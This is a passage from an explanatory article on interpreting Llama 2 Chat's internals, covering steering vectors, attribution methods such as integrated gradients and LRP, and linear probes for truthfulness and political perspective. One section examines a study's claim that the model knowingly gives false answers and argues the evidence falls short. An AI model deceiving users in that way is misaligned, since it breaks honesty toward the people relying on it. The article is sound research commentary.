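# Explaining a chat model's outputs from its internal representations, with Llama 2 Chat as the case

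## Llama 2 Chat and what an explanation of its internals claims

Llama 2 Chat is a family of three language models that Meta released in July 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given some text, each model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program builds a reply one token at a time by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again. Meta published the trained parameters, called weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and record every number they compute while producing an answer.

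Suppose the model answers one message formally and another with "Sure thing!". A user could ask it why, but the answer would be more generated text and might have little to do with how the model produced the original reply. Researchers who study the internals instead look at the lists of numbers the model computed while processing each message, and try to work out which of them the reply depended on. Their claims range from "this list of numbers differs between formal and casual messages" to "this is why the reply was formal", which is much harder to support.

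### How Meta made the models, and why researchers use them

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained Llama 2 Chat. Meta first trained base models, which only predict text, on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available data. For supervised fine-tuning, annotators then wrote 27,540 prompts with good answers, and Meta trained the models to predict each answer from its prompt.

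The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model and chose the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons and trained two reward models on them (along with some public preference data), one to score helpfulness and one to score safety. A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, and its training minimises

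$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. Meta then trained five successive versions of the chat model against these scores. The early versions relied on rejection sampling: generate several answers to a prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and fine-tune on it. Later Meta added proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps updating the model on its own fresh, scored outputs.

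Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70B model and fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models on its samples, so their chat behaviour is partly copied from the 70B model. Finding the same internal pattern in all three sizes is therefore weaker evidence that the pattern is general than finding it in three independently trained models would be.

Llama 2 Chat models are popular in this research partly because their weights are open. Researchers can record and alter their internals, which they cannot do with a model available only through a company's interface. They can also compare the chat models with the matching base models. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, chose Llama 2 Chat to test their method on a model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and repeated part of the work on the 7B base model to see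 what carried over. The models also come in three sizes, so researchers can check whether a finding on the smallest holds in a larger one.

The Llama 2 models are old now. Even in 2023, the 70B base model solved 56.8% of the school mathematics problems in one standard test, against 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which has itself long been overtaken. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that physicists can gather evidence about a universe that stays the same, whereas language models go out of date, and a result about one model's internals may not hold in a successor with different training data or a different architecture.

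### One prompt, from text to next token

Take the message "Could you kindly inform me when the library opens?" The chat model never receives it bare. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the template, which runs in this order:

1. a marker for the start of the text
2. an opening instruction tag
3. a system message inside its own pair of tags (this part is optional, and holds standing instructions such as "answer briefly")
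4. the user's message
5. a closing instruction tag
6. the model's reply, and a marker for the end of the text

In a longer conversation, the pattern repeats for each exchange. The base model does not require this pattern and continues whatever text follows the start marker.

The tokenizer cuts the whole sequence into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, and the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. From there on it works only with vectors. Their length stays the same through all the layers, the successive stages of computation, and Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the dimensions:

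| Model | Layers | Numbers in each vector |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 4,096 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 |
| 70B | 80 | 8,192 |

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. For a 20-token prompt, the 7B model produces 640 activations, about 2.6 million numbers in total, before it generates any output.

Every layer does two things, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write as two additions:

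$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ is the state on entering layer $l$. Both steps add to this state instead of overwriting it, and the running total for each token is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and a head computes three smaller vectors from every token's state: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

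$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, converts the result back to full width and adds it to the stream at position $i$. A head updating the closing tag might put most of its weight on "kindly" and so bring over information about the message's tone. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of this step as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second writes associated information into the stream.

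After the last layer, the model compares the final vector $x$ at the last position with an output vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot x, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Because $x$ is a sum of everything the layers added, the logit for "Certainly" is also a sum, with one term for each attention head and each feed-forward step. Several methods for assigning credit start from this fact. However, Llama 2 rescales $x$ before using it, a step that simplified equations like these leave out, so the terms add up exactly only if we treat the scale as fixed.

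The template helps explain where researchers read activations, a choice that recurs throughout this research. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, Llama has no special tokens before the assistant's response, so the prompt ends with the closing instruction tag. That tag starts from the same vector in every conversation, because Llama 2 handles word order inside attention and adds no position signal to the residual stream. Any information about the user's message in the activation there must therefore have come through attention from earlier tokens. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from this position, which makes it a natural place to look for a summary of the request. Panickssery and colleagues instead append an answer letter, A or B, to a multiple-choice question and read the activation at that letter. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a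 Llama 3 template that ends with a header announcing the assistant, so anyone repeating a Llama 2 experiment on the newer model has to choose again where to read.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the difference between two activations is an arrow. Most of the work on Llama 2 Chat relies on the idea that some of these arrows represent concepts. The classic example comes from older models of word meaning, where the arrow from "king" to "queen" was roughly parallel to the arrow from "man" to "woman". If formality works the same way, the arrow from "buy" to "purchase" should be roughly parallel to the arrow from "start" to "commence".

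This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) noted in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people used the term in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between matched pairs all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) can measure how strongly the concept is present. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

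They then proved connections between the three. The link from the first sense to the second takes only a line. Suppose the output vectors satisfy $u_{\text{purchase}} - u_{\text{buy}} = \alpha w$, where $w$ is the formality direction and $\alpha$ is a positive number that may differ from pair to pair. The formula for the probabilities then gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{purchase})}{P(\text{buy})} = x \cdot (u_{\text{purchase}} - u_{\text{buy}}) = \alpha \, (x \cdot w)$$

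so the same weighted sum $x \cdot w$ governs the choice between the formal and the casual word in every pair.

Park and colleagues also found that training does not determine the angles between concept directions, though researchers often read a small angle as a sign that two concepts are related. Training constrains only the model's probabilities, and one can stretch and skew all the output vectors with an invertible matrix, apply the compensating change to the activations, and get exactly the same probabilities with different angles. They propose measuring angles differently, so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of the person it describes, are perpendicular. They estimate this measure from how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary, but concede that they have no principle for choosing a single version.

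Their experiments on Llama 2 7B found such directions for concepts including sex, translation between languages, plurals and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation of part to whole. Lee and colleagues caution that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so perpendicular concepts are less impressive than they look. They also caution that the theory covers only the last layer, while experimenters mostly find the clearest directions and the most effective interventions in the middle layers, a mismatch nobody has explained.

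The hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. Other models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and cleanly separated "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that a direction approximates some human-readable features well over a useful range. The weaker claim that *some* concepts are directions is also flawed, because no counterexample can refute it.

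Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of texts. "Formality is a direction in Llama 2 Chat" would become something like "In the 7B chat model, at the closing instruction tag after layer 15, a linear function predicts human ratings of formality on customer e-mails to within a stated error." This version is worth testing because it could turn out to be wrong. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when identifying whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's.

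They also distinguish whether a concept is represented linearly in the activation from whether the rest of the model uses it to produce the output. The literature tends to treat these as the same question.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning the model never used, which could be worse than having no explanation.

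Labeling vectors carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is strong in formal messages, calls it "formality", and shows a persuasive chart in which it is active on letters to banks but not on texts to friends. The direction might instead track the words "kindly" and "sir", and the model might choose its tone through a different mechanism.

Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use much the same definition and cite earlier researchers who admit that it is loose and that the field has no agreed formal definition. They argue that existing tests of models' written explanations look only at outputs, and so measure whether the outputs are consistent with one another. Experiments on activations can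 do better because they intervene in the process itself, but they are still indirect. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes all current measures of faithfulness as proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

### Four kinds of experiment

The most useful checklist for this evidence is in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a paper better known for reading truthfulness out of Llama 2 Chat. It distinguishes experiments on correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery. Formality is a harmless concept to try them on, and it can be measured in Llama 2 Chat's replies. This example assumes that the model tends to match the user's tone, answering formal messages formally and casual ones casually.

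A correlation experiment begins with contrast pairs, here a formal and a casual version of the same request. The researcher records the activation at the closing tag for each version, finds a direction $v$ that separates the two groups, and tests it on new messages, preferably of a different kind from the first set. High accuracy shows that information about formality, or about something correlated with it, is available at that point in the model, but not which of the two it is. If the formal messages in the sample are mostly about business, the direction may partly encode business; Park and colleagues warn that a probe picks up correlated concepts in this way. High accuracy also does not show that later layers use the information. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a component can be very active and still have no effect, because a later layer cancels it.

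To manipulate the representation, the researcher adds the direction $v$ to the activation, $x' = x + c\,v$, where $c$ can be positive or negative and sets the strength, and compares the replies with a baseline. If casual requests now get replies that open with "Dear Sir or Madam", then $v$ can cause formal writing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researcher changed only the activation and the output changed as a result. However, $v$ may not have this effect in normal use, since the added vector may be larger than anything that occurs there or may push the model through a pathway it does not ordinarily take. The replies might also have become longer and colder, in which case "formality" is too narrow a name for what $v$ does.

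Termination asks whether the model needs the direction. One subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $v$,

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

and checks whether the behaviour suffers. If the model stops matching the user's tone and otherwise writes as well as before, its tone-matching on those prompts depended on $v$. The second condition matters, since a model that has started to write gibberish has also stopped matching anyone's tone. A null result is harder to read. The model may carry the same information along other directions, or later layers may look back at the user's words and work out the tone again.

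Recovery is the most demanding of the four tests. The researcher removes all information about formality from the activations, puts back only the component along $v$, and checks whether tone-matching returns. If it does, $v$ is sufficient, given the rest of the network. This conclusion requires the removal to be complete, because any remaining trace of formality could produce the recovery without $v$. Even a direction that passes all four tests might need a different name, because the tests constrain what a vector does more tightly than what it means.

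Zou and colleagues ran three of the four tests on the 13B chat model, and their results show why the distinctions matter. They studied the concept of utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, using pairs of short scenarios in which one was better than the other. They extracted the direction in several ways and ran the same tests on each version. To test correlation, they checked whether the direction picked out the better scenario. To test manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway, had the model continue each one with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to determine which continuation was more positive. To test termination, they removed the direction and measured the loss of accuracy.

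Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, produced the direction with the highest accuracy, but adding or subtracting that direction changed the model's writing little or not at all. A researcher who tested only accuracy would therefore have picked a direction with almost no influence on what the model wrote. Another method produced a direction that classified the scenarios accurately and steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The simplest supervised method, which subtracts the average activation for the bad scenarios from the average for the good ones, performed best overall.

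A weakness of the manipulation score is that a sentiment classifier measures how cheerful a text sounds, which is related to utility but not the same. The comparison also included no recovery test, so it doesn't show whether even the best-scoring direction is sufficient.

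## Assigning credit for an answer to input words and internal units

Attribution methods start from the model's answer, whereas the experiments on formality and utility start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. Given a prompt and one output, such as the logit for "Certainly", attribution methods score each input word by how much it contributed to that output, and some also score the model's internal units. Contribution can reasonably be defined in several ways, which can give different scores even for a function of two numbers.

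Attributions also depend on which output is being explained. The logit for "Certainly" may be high because the message was polite, or just because the word is a grammatical way to begin a reply. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a contrastive version that attributes the difference between two logits. Subtracting the logit for "Sure" from the logit for "Certainly" cancels whatever raised both equally, so the remaining difference more closely reflects formality.

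### Attention weights, gradients and Shapley values

Attention weights are the easiest candidate to obtain, since the model computes them anyway, but Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider raw attention weights unfaithful as explanations. A head updating the closing instruction tag might put 60% of its weight on "kindly", yet add almost nothing from that word to the residual stream because the word's value vector is tiny. The weights are also the same whether one wants to explain "Certainly" or "Sure", and they don't account for the feed-forward steps.

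Gradients do depend on the output. The gradient is the slope of the logit with respect to each input number, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimated contribution:

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

A word enters Llama 2 as thousands of numbers, so its score is the sum of each number multiplied by the output's slope with respect to that number. These scores are exact for a linear function such as $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, but they can be badly wrong for a nonlinear function, because its slope changes from point to point.

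Gradients and one-at-a-time deletion can both miss inputs whose effect has saturated. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a small network like $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1. The inputs could stand for two polite words, either of which is enough to produce a formal reply. Their sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input leaves $f$ unchanged and both gradients are zero. Deleting one word also leaves $f$ unchanged, because $f(0,1)$ is still 1. But deleting both takes $f$ to 0, so the words do matter.

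Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to $(1,1)$, so $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so integrating it gives each input a score of 0.5. The scores add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$. For any function that is smooth enough, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

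Shapley values, which come from game theory, credit each word with the average change it causes when words are added one at a time, starting from none, across all possible orders. In the example, whichever input comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each again averages 0.5. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on this idea and proved that, within a broad class of additive scores, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

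| Method | Credit to each input | Change it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | a tiny nudge to one input |
| Deleting one input | 0 | removing one while the other stays |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | raising both from zero together |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.5 | adding one at a time, averaged over orders |

These numbers are all correct, but they differ because they measure different changes. Even the last two methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, can disagree. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it sets the value of $f$ all along the line from the baseline to the inputs, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these results is "somewhat subjective".

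The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline in the first example already contains one of the polite words, $f$ never changes along the line and both scores fall to zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding (the vector the model looks up for a token). The point halfway between that and the vector for "kindly" doesn't correspond to any word, so part of the score comes from inputs that never appeared in training. Shapley values have a similar problem because they require running the model on sentence fragments. They also take a lot of computation, since a single ordering of $n$ words takes about $n$ runs of the model.

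### Following credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, began as a way of scoring the pixels that led an image classifier to its decision. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each of their shares again, and so on down to the input. If unit $j$ computed $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$ and holds relevance $R_j$, each input to it receives a share in proportion to what it supplied:

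$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Suppose the logit for "Certainly" is 6, with 4 from hidden unit A and 2 from hidden unit B. If three quarters of A's value came from "kindly" and the rest from "library", A passes 3 to "kindly" and 1 to "library", and B divides its 2 in the same way. The word scores add up to 6, as do the unit scores. Computing credit for words therefore also gives credit for hidden units. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this to score attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the layer that contained them.

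However, LRP's result depends on how the network is wired. Suppose a network computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs at 1. If it adds the inputs and then caps the sum, LRP passes the whole output back through the cap and gives each input 0.5. But a network can compute the same function as $1 - h$, where $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Here $h$ is zero, so the constant 1 accounts for the entire output and both inputs get zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises the same objection about products. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, LRP gives the 2 a score of 12 if the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, and 6 if it multiplies 2 by 3 first.

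This objection is weaker when the goal is to explain how a particular model works inside, because the explanation should then include how its computations are arranged. The order of multiplication still seems like a poor reason to double a word's importance.

Transformers are full of such products, since attention multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for these steps in *AttnLRP*. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half the credit. For normalisation, they treat the scale as fixed. For the softmax, with raw attention scores $x_i$ and resulting weights $s_i$, the rule is

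$$R_i = x_i \Big(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

where $R'$ is the relevance that arrived at the weights. The bracket is positive only if a weight received more than its proportional share of the total. The rule comes from a straight-line approximation to the softmax, and a constant term absorbs whatever the approximation misses, so the scores no longer add up exactly.

Achtibat and colleagues had a practical reason to accept inexact conservation at the softmax. On Llama 2 7B, two alternatives that enforced exact conservation there produced relevance scores as large as $10^{15}$, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP. In this example, the model read a passage about Mount Everest and had to say how high the 1922 expedition climbed. AttnLRP assigned the most credit to the correct figure in the passage. CP-LRP, an earlier version that treats attention weights as constants, assigned a lot to the marker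 for the start of the text. Conservation may also fail elsewhere. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that existing versions for transformers ignored positional encoding, which handles word order, and so violated conservation.

To study hidden units, Achtibat and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a smaller model from another family. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and one neuron in the feed-forward step of layer 17 had a notably high relevance score. The sentences that activated this neuron most were about cold weather, and the vector it writes to the residual stream made words such as "freezing" and "skiing" more likely. When the researchers switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

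The result combines two interventions, so the amplified neuron might have changed the answer on its own. The relevance score is a calculated share of the credit for an answer and involves no intervention on the unit, unlike activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run.

### Checking attributions by removing words

If an attribution has found the words that matter, removing them should change the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two standard tests. The comprehensiveness test removes the top-ranked words and measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

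Achtibat and colleagues tested attribution methods on Llama 2 7B by replacing token embeddings with zeros one at a time, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order, and recording the logit at each step. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they scored each method by the area between the two logit curves. The tasks were predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles and classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

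| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, did much worse than a random ranking on Wikipedia. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients but much worse than AttnLRP, despite their neater theory. Achtibat and colleagues left Shapley values out of this comparison because of the computation they require.

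This is the best evidence here on a Llama 2 model, but it comes from the base model, with an extra trained layer for the film reviews, so the ranking may not carry over unchanged to Llama 2 Chat. The zeros are also a problem, because a logit may fall just because the input has become strange. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up the effects of the artificial input, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method.

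### The ICE study

One way to allow for the strangeness of text with words removed is to compare the chosen words with random words, since removing the rest mangles the text equally in both cases. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this in *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation). They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. They used 500 examples from each of four English tasks: judging sentiment in short film-review snippets, judging sentiment in long reviews, identifying news topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For attributions, they used gradients and attention weights averaged over all heads and layers.

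For each example they kept the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples, filtering out words that would give away the label. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty input a score of 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words retain 79% of the increase over the empty input. The calculation is repeated for 50 random sets of the same size, and the attribution's win rate is the share of those sets that it beats. A useless ranking should have a win rate of about 50%.

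There were 56 settings with deletion, one for each combination of seven models, four tasks and two attribution methods. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of them, 14 of which used gradients. Gradients sometimes ranked "a" above the adjectives in a film review.

Half of these 18 results are within five points of 50%, roughly the margin of error the study gives for some of its other results, so "worse than chance" is a bit strong for many of them. The scoring also counts ties as losses, and in a very short snippet a random set of words will sometimes be identical to the highlighted one, which pushes the true chance level below 50%. Some results are still clearly bad. Gradients on GPT-2, for example, won only 29.5% of the time on the sentence-pair task. Even where the results were near chance, a user could have highlighted words at random and done about as well.

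The method of removal changed some verdicts. Attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% on the sentence-pair task with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In Qwen, the two figures were nearly equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. In five of the 28 attention settings, switching methods moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

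They also checked whether attributions that look right to people do better. In the sentence-pair task, human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. They measured how much those words overlapped with the top-ranked tokens in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. This overlap's correlation with the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model and method. The test covered only one task, and its samples of roughly 350 to 500 examples were too small to rule out a weak correlation, but they would have revealed a strong one. Agreement with human highlights is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

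ICE tested neither Llama 2 nor LRP, and it left integrated gradients out of the large-model tests because of memory limits. Its results are a reason to distrust highlights that haven't been tested, especially those from gradients, but they provide little evidence about whether AttnLRP's lead over other methods is justified.

### What attribution leaves out

Even a good list of important words can miss how they work together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model that must match "Rodney" in a claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. High scores for both mentions do not show that the model connected them. The thesis also found that highlights can score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a model used the context it was given. Predicting what the model would do with a different input is even harder.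 Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof that SHAP and integrated gradients are unreliable for this in realistic settings.

Even a correct attribution does not show why an input word affected the output. Suppose "kindly" did raise the logit for "Certainly". The model might have represented the message as formal, the user as elderly, or the exchange as a business letter, or it might only have learned that the two words tend to occur together. "Kindly" would get a high score in all four cases. Scoring hidden units has the same limitation, because a relevance score identifies a unit without showing what it represents. Achtibat and colleagues learned that their Arctic neuron had to do with cold by reading the sentences that activated it and the words it promoted.

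## Reading concepts from hidden states with linear probes

Researchers use linear probes to find out what an activation represents, which attribution does not show. They have trained probes on Llama 2 Chat's activations for concepts including truthfulness, political perspective and attributes of the user.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, record the activation $h$ at the last token of each training statement, subtract the average activation $\mu$, and model the probability that the statement is true as

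$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

Training adjusts $w$ until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. The trained $w$ is the "truth direction" for that layer. A simpler option is to set $w$ to the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in the utility experiments. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls this mass-mean probing, and concludes from probing and causal experiments that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

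A probe for the 7B model has 4,096 weights. It can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if it is trained on fewer statements than that, so it should be judged only on new statements. Most studies report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a fully reversed ranking.

### Truthfulness in Llama 2 Chat

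Zou and colleagues wanted to find a truth direction without labelled statements. Their method works as follows:

1. Put each question and a candidate answer into a template that asks the model to consider how truthful the answer is, and that ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Record the activation $h_i$ at the last token, where the model is about to predict a word like "high" or "low".
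3. Group the examples into random pairs, subtract one activation from the other, and normalise the difference.
4. Compute the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction $v$ along which they vary most. This is the reading vector.
5. Score a new answer by the dot product $v \cdot h$.

When a pair contains one true and one false answer, the difference between the activations should include a component for truthfulness. Other differences, such as topic and length, vary in direction from pair to pair. If the template makes truthfulness the largest consistent source of variation, the first principal component will capture it. But the method returns the largest source of variation whatever it is, so the component may capture something else. On other question sets, Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the sampled examples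 happened to differ in some superficial way.

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but they used labelled examples (25 in one version, five or six in the others) to choose the vector's sign and layer. The computation doesn't determine whether $v$ or $-v$ points towards "true", because both account for the same variation, and it gives a different vector at every layer. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In one 13B experiment, the layer they chose with labelled examples gave 54.2% accuracy, while the best layer on the test gave 64.2%.

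Zou and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The method picks the answer with the highest score. They compared it with two baselines that use only the model's outputs. Standard scoring picks the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. The rating baseline prompts the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high", then averages the steps, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

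| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Reading activations, science questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Reading activations, model-written examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% |
| Reading activations, TruthfulQA sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

The three sets of examples were 50 science exam questions, five examples written by the 13B chat model, and six sample questions from the original TruthfulQA code, with false answers added. It is impressive that such small and different sets gave similar results. The advantage over simply asking the model varied by model size. Reading activations scored 23 to 27 points above the rating baseline in the 7B model and 7 to 11 points above it in the 70B model. In the 13B model, it gained at most 4 points, and with the science questions it fell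 slightly below the baseline. The science-question result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 runs, so it is best treated as a tie.

### Do the models knowingly give false answers?

Zou and colleagues conclude that the low standard scores come largely from cases where the model "knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness", which they call dishonesty. They also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the rating score rises with model size but the standard score doesn't.

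This goes well beyond the evidence. In standard scoring the model doesn't assert anything, since the test only compares the probabilities it assigns to texts that someone else wrote. "You will get arthritis" may be a probable continuation of a question about cracking knuckles because people have often written it. A larger model may imitate such writing better, which would keep its score low without any change in honesty.

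The rating baseline also weakens the claim. Asking the 70B model for a rating closes 29 points of the 40-point gap between standard scoring and the best activation result. If the model were concealing information, asking would probably not recover most of it.

The remaining points may not come from a hidden belief either. The method uses a template about truthfulness and reads the activation just before the model would answer, so it may be reading the rating the model is about to give, in a finer form than seven verbal labels allow. An experiment with misleading prompts fits this explanation. When the user gave a random opinion about the right rating, accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9% in the 7B model and from 49.7% to 37.8% in the 13B model. At the middle token of the word "truthfulness", accuracy hardly changed, going from 52.4% to 51.8% in the 7B model and staying at 50.6%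 in the 13B model. The last token seems to hold something closer to an upcoming answer, which a user can sway, than to a settled belief.

Showing that the model lied would require a false statement in its own reply and evidence that it represented the statement as false while writing it. The TruthfulQA results support the weaker claim that activations in the 7B and 70B models contain information about correctness that neither baseline extracts. That information is unlikely to reflect only how common a claim is, because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular. It could still include how careful or expert an answer sounds.

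### Political perspective in the 7B chat model

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, ran more of the standard checks. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat for a statement by each of 552 US politicians, started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the output of every attention head. The 7B model has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so they trained 1,024 separate probes. The target was a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from voting records. As the target is a number, they used ridge regression, which minimises

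$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the head's output for politician $i$, $y_i$ is the politician's score, and the last term keeps the weights small to limit overfitting.

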